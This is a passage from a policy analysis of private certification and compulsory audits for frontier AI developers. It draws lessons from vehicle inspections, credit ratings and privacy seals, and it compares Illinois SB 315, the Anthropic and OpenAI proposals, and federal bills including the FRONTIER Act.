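The commission would find it hardest to revoke a license when most of the industry shared one certifier. Suppose the five clients are five of the six leading developers, and one of them causes a disaster. Revocation would destroy protection worth $1 billion, $800 million of it belonging to the four companies that harmed nobody, and those companies would lobby hard against it. Revocation would also leave five developers with no certifier watching them just after a disaster. The remaining certifiers, having served only one leading developer between them, could not take on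 five more at once. Officials might reasonably decide to let the certifier keep its license.

Developers could anticipate this and choose the largest certifier because the state would hesitate to close it. A rule meant to keep developers from crowding into a lax certifier would then encourage that crowding. A commission with milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, could act sooner, and its threats would be more credible. But those penalties would fall mainly on the certifier, so clients would have less reason to avoid a lax one.

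### Vehicle inspections in New York and Chile

Many governments license private garages to test cars' emissions. Drivers want to pass, and the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly harms other people. A developer choosing a certifier has similar incentives.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests by 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed. Most stations also did repairs, which brought in far more money than the tests. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

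In the simplest comparison, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Controlling for the neighborhood, the year, and each car's make, model, age and mileage made the effect slightly larger. Because only 7% of cars failed, a station with one more competitor passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Stations with many others nearby might differ in ways unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Some stations tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had little effect on newer cars. It also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were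 less likely to switch stations.

Stations in their first year of business responded to competition more strongly than established ones. This suggests that newcomers may not keep established AI certifiers honest, since a new certifier would also have to win its first clients from competitors. New York was also policing its stations. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

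The effect in New York may be small because many stations there already had competitors. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government holds public tenders to decide which firms, and how many, may inspect cars in each local market. About half of the more than 50 markets had only one firm. Between 2013 and 2024, the government held tenders to add competitors in 13 markets. The paper uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived.

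A new competitor raised the pass rate at an existing car inspection firm by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions part of the inspection, the rate rose by about five points from 90%, so firms failed about half as many cars. The effect was largest where the new competitor ended a monopoly, and further competitors made little difference. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened, which suggests that existing firms were building a reputation for easy passes. Monitoring stations in the affected markets recorded about 20% more air pollution. Inspections became 26% faster, perhaps because inspectors were less thorough, but cleanliness and other measures of service did not improve.

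Two firms in the same town had good reason to both stay honest, because if both cheated, they would share the same customers as before and each would risk losing its concession. But a firm that stayed honest while its competitor cheated would lose customers, and in practice firms failed to stay honest together. Enforcement is also harder when every firm cheats, because the government can no longer spot a lax firm by its unusual pass rate.

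The Chilean study provides stronger evidence than the New York one because it followed the same firms as competition increased. Its results are worrying for frontier AI, which may have only two or three specialized certifiers. If AI certifiers behave like Chilean inspection firms, most of the damage to standards would come when the second certifier enters the market. But the Chilean government had already decided what a car must do to pass, whereas Ball wants competition partly to discover what the tests for AI should be. Vehicle inspections provide no evidence about how valuable that would be. A single AI certifier might also write a lax or needlessly expensive standard, with no rival to demonstrate a better one.

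### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and want it to be accurate. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, then increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

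*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in how fast Fitch grew across industries to estimate the effect of competition on the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's share of an industry grew, both agencies gave higher ratings in that industry, and their ratings became less closely related to the returns investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

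Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. An agency accepts angering clients today because a reputation for accuracy will bring it profits later. A competitor takes some of those profits, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Companies shopping around for a high rating probably did not cause the decline, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. An AI developer could avoid a strict certifier, so certifiers would also face pressure from developers shopping for a lenient one.

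Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but were concerned that hidden differences between industries might explain both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings. After controlling for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for industry differences, but differently, so the disagreement is over statistical method, and the evidence from corporate ratings does not settle whether competition inflates ratings.

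Research on ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also reports that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition has apparently improved some kinds of financial judgment. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which the ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. They also cite research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them, at least indirectly, and analysts make short-term predictions that soon prove right or wrong. Bond issuers, by contrast, pay for their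 own ratings, and agencies rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before they mature, so a bad rating may go unnoticed for a long time. AI certification resembles bond ratings in both respects, because the developer pays and a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years.

### TRUSTe's website seals

A certifier with lax standards can attract untrustworthy clients even if those standards do not fall over time. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman studied TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites. He argued that such certifiers did little to verify whether a site deserved trust, so their seals appealed most to untrustworthy sites.

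The research summary *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compares sites that had a TRUSTe seal with those that did not, using a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites and safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor. By those ratings, 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained among complex commercial sites.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants, on average, failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. These figures are evidence that TRUSTe did some checking, but they do not show that the sites it passed were safe. Edelman's measure also has weaknesses. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a site can have an acceptable privacy policy and still be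 dangerous in other ways.

TRUSTe had a competitor, BBBOnline, with somewhat stricter requirements. Edelman did not measure how competition affected either certifier, so his study cannot show that competition made TRUSTe lax. But BBBOnline's stricter requirements evidently did not force TRUSTe to match them. Most visitors to a website could see a seal without knowing how much checking it involved, and a site had little reason to seek the stricter one.

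### The children's privacy programs

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) provides a close precedent for certifiers that can give their clients legal protection. It restricts how websites and apps collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, can approve private programs to oversee websites. If a website joins an approved program and follows its guidelines, the law treats the website as complying with the FTC's rule. Websites can choose among several programs, which generally charge them fees.

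This protection is narrower than the one Ball proposes because it covers only compliance with a single privacy rule, not injury claims. Membership is voluntary, but a website that leaves a program must still protect children's information under the rule. The FTC requires every program's guidelines to protect children at least as well as the federal rule does, and since 2013 it has required each program to review every member at least once a year.

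TRUSTe ran one of the approved programs. In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over its privacy seals in general. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every company with a seal each year, but according to the FTC, it failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to give the FTC more information about its children's program, which kept its approval. The race-to-the-bottom argument would predict such lapses, because skipping a yearly check saves the certifier money and spares the client trouble, but the FTC did not allege that TRUSTe skipped checks to beat its competitors.

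In August 2021, about 20 years after approving its first program, the FTC removed one from its approved list for the first time. FTC staff had warned the program's operator, Aristotle International, in January that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough, and they were not satisfied with its answers. Aristotle gave notice in June that it would withdraw. The removal worked much like the shared penalty in Ball's framework, because even members that had followed every guideline could no longer rely on Aristotle's approval, though they could apply to another program.

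Two cases are too few to show how willing the FTC is to punish a failing program. But one removal in 20 years would not deter many clients from choosing a lenient certifier. In both cases the problem was monitoring, which a common minimum standard does not guarantee.

### Ways to keep competition from lowering standards

A common minimum standard stops a certifier from competing by publishing easier rules than its rivals. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have provided such a standard, but the enacted law does not. Certifiers could still apply the standard loosely, as New York's inspection stations did with the state's emissions rules. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners were unlikely to have repaired so many cars so quickly,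 so inspectors had probably adjusted the results. A minimum standard is still worth having, because without one nobody can say whether a certifier should have failed a particular model.

If developers are assigned to certifiers at random, a certifier cannot win clients by being lenient. Random assignment was one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported pollution much more truthfully. But it also removes the reward for being faster, cheaper or better, and that reward is Ball's reason for wanting several certifiers. The state could restore part of the reward by having independent experts repeat some of each certifier's tests, then assigning more developers to the certifiers whose results the experts confirmed.

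Limits on switching would preserve more choice. Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning each driver to an inspection station but letting drivers switch if they pay a tax or trade places with someone assigned elsewhere. They calculate that trading, if it cost nothing to arrange, would work as well as giving each market to a single firm, and that a tax would work slightly less well. Trading would be impractical with only a handful of developers. A fee is possible but would have to be large. A developer that saves $5 million a year by switching to a lax certifier would recover a one-time fee of $5 million in a year. A three-year ban on switching would be more effective, but it could trap a developer with a slow or incompetent certifier.

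Allowing developers to switch certifiers is most dangerous just after they fail a review. Drivers in New York whose cars failed inspection could take them to another station, and an AI developer could do the same with a model. A legislature could require developers to disclose every certifier they have approached and to give each new certifier the previous one's findings. This would place little burden on honest developers, who could still leave a certifier that had treated them badly.

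Barahona and colleagues would go further and give each market to a single firm. Firms would compete for the concession in a public tender, and the winner would face no competition while it held the concession. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have such arrangements for vehicle inspections. In Chile, larger tenders attracted more bidders and lower prices, so the researchers doubt that drivers would pay more. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31.3% higher than they would be with a single inspection firm. A tender for AI certification would be harder to run, because the state would have to specify the work before anyone had settled on a good test. If the winner proved incompetent, no experienced competitor would be ready to replace it.

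Published results would help customers and insurers reward strict certifiers. A 2025 change to the COPPA rule moves in this direction by requiring the children's privacy programs to publish lists of their members, so that outsiders can examine the websites each program has approved. For frontier AI, however, counting disasters would reveal little about how strict a certifier is. A certifier with five clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a major harm, has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. A much stricter certifier, whose five clients each have a 0.2% yearly chance, has about a 90% chance, so a clean record over a decade would hardly distinguish the two.

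Customers would not learn much about a certifier's leniency from its pass rate either. Bennett and colleagues used 28 million emissions tests to measure a small difference in leniency, while AI certifiers might issue a few dozen certificates a year. Customers would learn more from published results of repeat tests, like the back-checks in Gujarat.

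## How voluntary certification compares with compulsory audits and federal plans

A legislature can order frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, as Illinois did in July 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a plan for compulsory outside checks, and a bill now in Congress would require such checks nationwide. These designs also use private auditors, but because the law makes developers take part, they do not need to offer protection from lawsuits as a reward.

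### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

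Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, nearly the same companies as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. They must register with the state's emergency management agency a year earlier and share the cost of running the program, which gives the agency funding that California's SB 813 does not provide.

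In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license auditors. An auditor must be competent, have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state's copy is also redacted.

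The audit mainly tests whether a company keeps its own promises. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but it does not set the thresholds. One developer might promise to hold back any model that gives an amateur meaningful help in making a pathogen, while another might promise to hold a model back only if amateurs using it usually succeed. Both would pass the audit if they kept their promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

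A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, the fine is large enough to make a limited audit cheaper than skipping it, but it gives a developer little reason to buy a deeper one. The law does not specify how deep an audit must go, and a bad audit report does not stop a release.

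The act gives injured people no new right to sue over violations, but it preserves their existing rights and remedies. The dialysis patient in the earlier example could still sue for negligence. She could cite the published audit report if it showed that the developer had ignored its own safeguards, and the developer could cite a favorable one. The result is similar to California's, in that the audit is one more piece of evidence, but Illinois makes the audit compulsory.

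The Illinois audits begin on the same day as SB 813's deadline for California to publish its criteria for IVOs. Developers may well hire California's IVOs for them, although neither law requires it.

### Anthropic's plan and the comparison with aviation

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts how Anthropic's position changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the company expected the law to eventually require some kind of third-party testing before developers could deploy models widely. But it thought nobody yet knew what tests would be appropriate, and it wanted industry, government and academics to try prototypes first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the dangers had arrived and that transparency rules were no longer enough.

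Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted regulation modeled on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

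Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside his essay. Each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the developer's analysis, whether the redactions were justified, and whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the evaluator Anthropic proposes would also check whether the company's conclusions were right.

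Two further details of Anthropic's proposal address weaknesses in the California scheme. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review, such as slow or grudging answers to questions. Anthropic also proposed government money or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, which resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment. It did not propose random assignment, so developers would apparently still choose their evaluators.

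The comparison with aviation is strongest on timing, because regulators check an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas a lawsuit comes after somebody is hurt. It is weaker on what to check, because aviation regulators based their rules on decades of experience, and nobody has agreed on how much risk a frontier model may pose. The 737 MAX is also an awkward precedent, because the FAA depended on Boeing for information even though approval was compulsory.

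A power to block releases would also raise the stakes of every evaluation. If a one-month delay cost a developer $500 million in sales, the company would press its evaluator over a doubtful finding much harder than it would if only a voluntary certificate were at stake. The pooled fund would therefore be needed, because without it evaluators would be paid by the companies whose releases their findings could delay.

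### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, divides the work among three kinds of reviewer:

1. An independent auditor, whom the developer retains, checks each year whether the company complies with frontier safety requirements, including its own framework.
2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Department of Commerce, evaluates the most capable models before public release.
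3. Organizations that CAISI has certified carry out periodic technical assessments. Their early priorities would include models that a company uses only internally, its security, and its progress toward AI that speeds up AI development.

CAISI could recommend precautions but could not stop a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

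Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She argued that the evaluation would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with them. If the deadline were six weeks and CAISI needed eight, even a compulsory evaluation would delay nothing. She also doubted the yearly audit because it would test whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions fair.

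Khan questioned whether to use private assessors at all. She suggested that, with roughly five frontier labs, the government might assess them itself, more quickly and more independently than a private industry that has to be built from nothing. This objection applies to Ball's framework and to SB 813 as much as to OpenAI's plan. Ball would answer that Congress is unlikely to pay for a good regulator and that developers would tell it less. Both concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI's plan already requires a well-funded CAISI to write the standards and certify the assessors.

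OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. Khan's main worry was that Congress can cancel a state law in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests, and there might be no working rules in between. Illinois's act addresses this problem by letting a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document, but only if it includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Unless Congress overrode the state's rules, developers would have to follow them until such a federal alternative existed.

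OpenAI wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This seems to conflict with the idea that developers will accept outside checks only in exchange for protection from lawsuits. It is not conclusive, because a safe harbor limited to misuse, like Ball's, might not count as "blanket", and Khan found the principle too brief to work as a legal standard. OpenAI was also asking in return for a single national rule, which would spare it from following several state laws. That exchange would require states to give up their authority instead of requiring injured people to give up their claims.

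### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft borrowed the IVO from California and made it compulsory. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, CAISI would license IVOs, and every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its own framework and whether that framework was good enough. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

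For three years, it would also have displaced state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Laws on the use of AI would have survived, as would common-law remedies, including negligence suits. This provision would have threatened much of SB 53 and the Illinois act but not the dialysis patient's claim.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that some industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the House draft.

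### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors. They developed it as part of the broader June framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into two tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

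| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A developer falls into a tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The revenue threshold for large developers is low enough that the bill would cover a company that spends heavily on powerful models before it has many customers. The Illinois act would not cover such a company because it sets the threshold at $500 million.

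The IVO would judge whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". SB 813 once used a similar phrase without defining it. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is an improvement, but applying it requires numbers that nobody has. Take a model with expected benefits of $100 billion that might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree by that much, and the estimate of the benefits would probably come largely from the developer.

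An IVO would report at least every six months, simultaneously to the developer and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion of those plans. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. Federal officials could see the unredacted version on request, unlike officials in Illinois. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days.

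The rules for licensing IVOs closely follow the 2025 version of SB 813. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests and methods. Several grounds for revoking a license are also almost the same, including a misleading plan, lost independence and obsolete methods. The ground that applies when an assessed model turns out to be too dangerous is fairer to the IVO than California's was, because the IVO keeps its license if it can show that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to act.

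The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat, provided the under secretary sent a different IVO and did so often enough for the first one to expect it, but the bill requires neither.

A developer that refused to hire an IVO or denied it access could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The consequences of a bad assessment are less clear. The bill penalizes failures to cooperate, respond and publish, but it does not expressly penalize a developer that responds to the IVO and declines to fix the problem. The strongest response is an emergency order, which is available when an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal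 use. A model might stay on the market if its risk exceeded the standard but was not imminent and catastrophic.

The bill also gives IVOs legal protection. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the licensed IVO that assessed it except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly skipped a test would owe the victims nothing. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and the practical reason for the protection is that a small auditing organization could neither pay for harm on that scale nor easily insure against it. But the risk of being sued is also one of the few pressures on an auditor that a friendly client cannot remove. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance takes the opposite approach, relying on insurers that have their own money at stake.

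Fathom praised the federal bill for setting one public standard and giving competing organizations revocable government licenses to apply it. The bill would give guaranteed customers and immunity to any organization that hopes to become a certifier, as Fathom did in 2025. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.

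Not every recent bill has moved toward compulsion. Ohio's House Bill 628 keeps the original exchange of verification for legal protection.

### The designs on the same questions

Ball's framework is the only voluntary design in this table.

| Design | Who hires and pays the reviewer | After a bad result | Lawsuits and state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | The developer chooses a licensed certifier, which may charge it | The developer loses its protection | Blocks most misuse suits; Ball prefers one federal rule |
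| Illinois SB 315 | The developer chooses and pays; no license needed | Fines if the developer broke the law or its own framework | Existing claims survive; equivalent federal rules can substitute for the state's |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer engages a qualified evaluator; government or pooled funding suggested | Under Amodei's proposal, the authorities can block or reverse a release | The proposals on evaluation do not address either |
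| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer retains the auditor; CAISI certifies technical assessors and evaluates some models itself | Publication; CAISI cannot block a release | No "blanket" safe harbor; displaces state laws on the same risks |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June) | The developer retains a licensed IVO | The IVO can refer violations for fines or court orders | Common-law claims survive; displaces state laws on model development for three years |
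| FRONTIER Act (July) | The developer retains a licensed IVO | Publication; an emergency order if the danger is imminent | IVOs are nearly immune after a catastrophe; state attorneys general can help enforce the act |

### What compulsion changes

The clearest advantage of compulsory audits is that developers cannot leave the scheme to avoid expensive tests or, as Leicht feared, just before their most dangerous releases.

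Compulsion does much less to prevent a race to the bottom. Gujarat's pollution audits and the vehicle inspections in New York and Chile were all compulsory, and in each case many inspectors passed what they should have failed. A company that has to buy an audit may want only the cheapest one that satisfies the law, whereas a company that volunteers may want one that impresses its customers. Illinois is the most exposed to this problem because its auditors need no license and a developer can hire a different one every year. The FRONTIER Act's licenses, frequent reports and extra assessments would make leniency riskier for an IVO, but developers would still choose their own IVO.

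Reviewers can also still be captured wherever the developer chooses them, which it does to some extent in every design in the table. Anthropic's pooled fund is the only proposal there that would weaken the financial tie between reviewer and developer. Making audits compulsory helps with access, since a company that faces a fine of $1 million a day can't easily punish a critical reviewer by withholding documents, but it doesn't stop the reviewer's staff from hoping for jobs at the company.

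Vague criteria remain a problem too, in different forms. Illinois avoids most of it by asking auditors a question they can answer, whether the developer did what it said it would do, but this lets the developer decide how safe is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act gives that decision to the IVO, but two competent IVOs could apply its test and reach opposite results. A developer that finds the test unfair could stay out in California but not under the FRONTIER Act, so business groups have more reason to object to vague wording in a compulsory law. An undeserved pass does the public less harm under the Illinois act than it would have under the first version of SB 813, because people injured by a model can still sue its developer.
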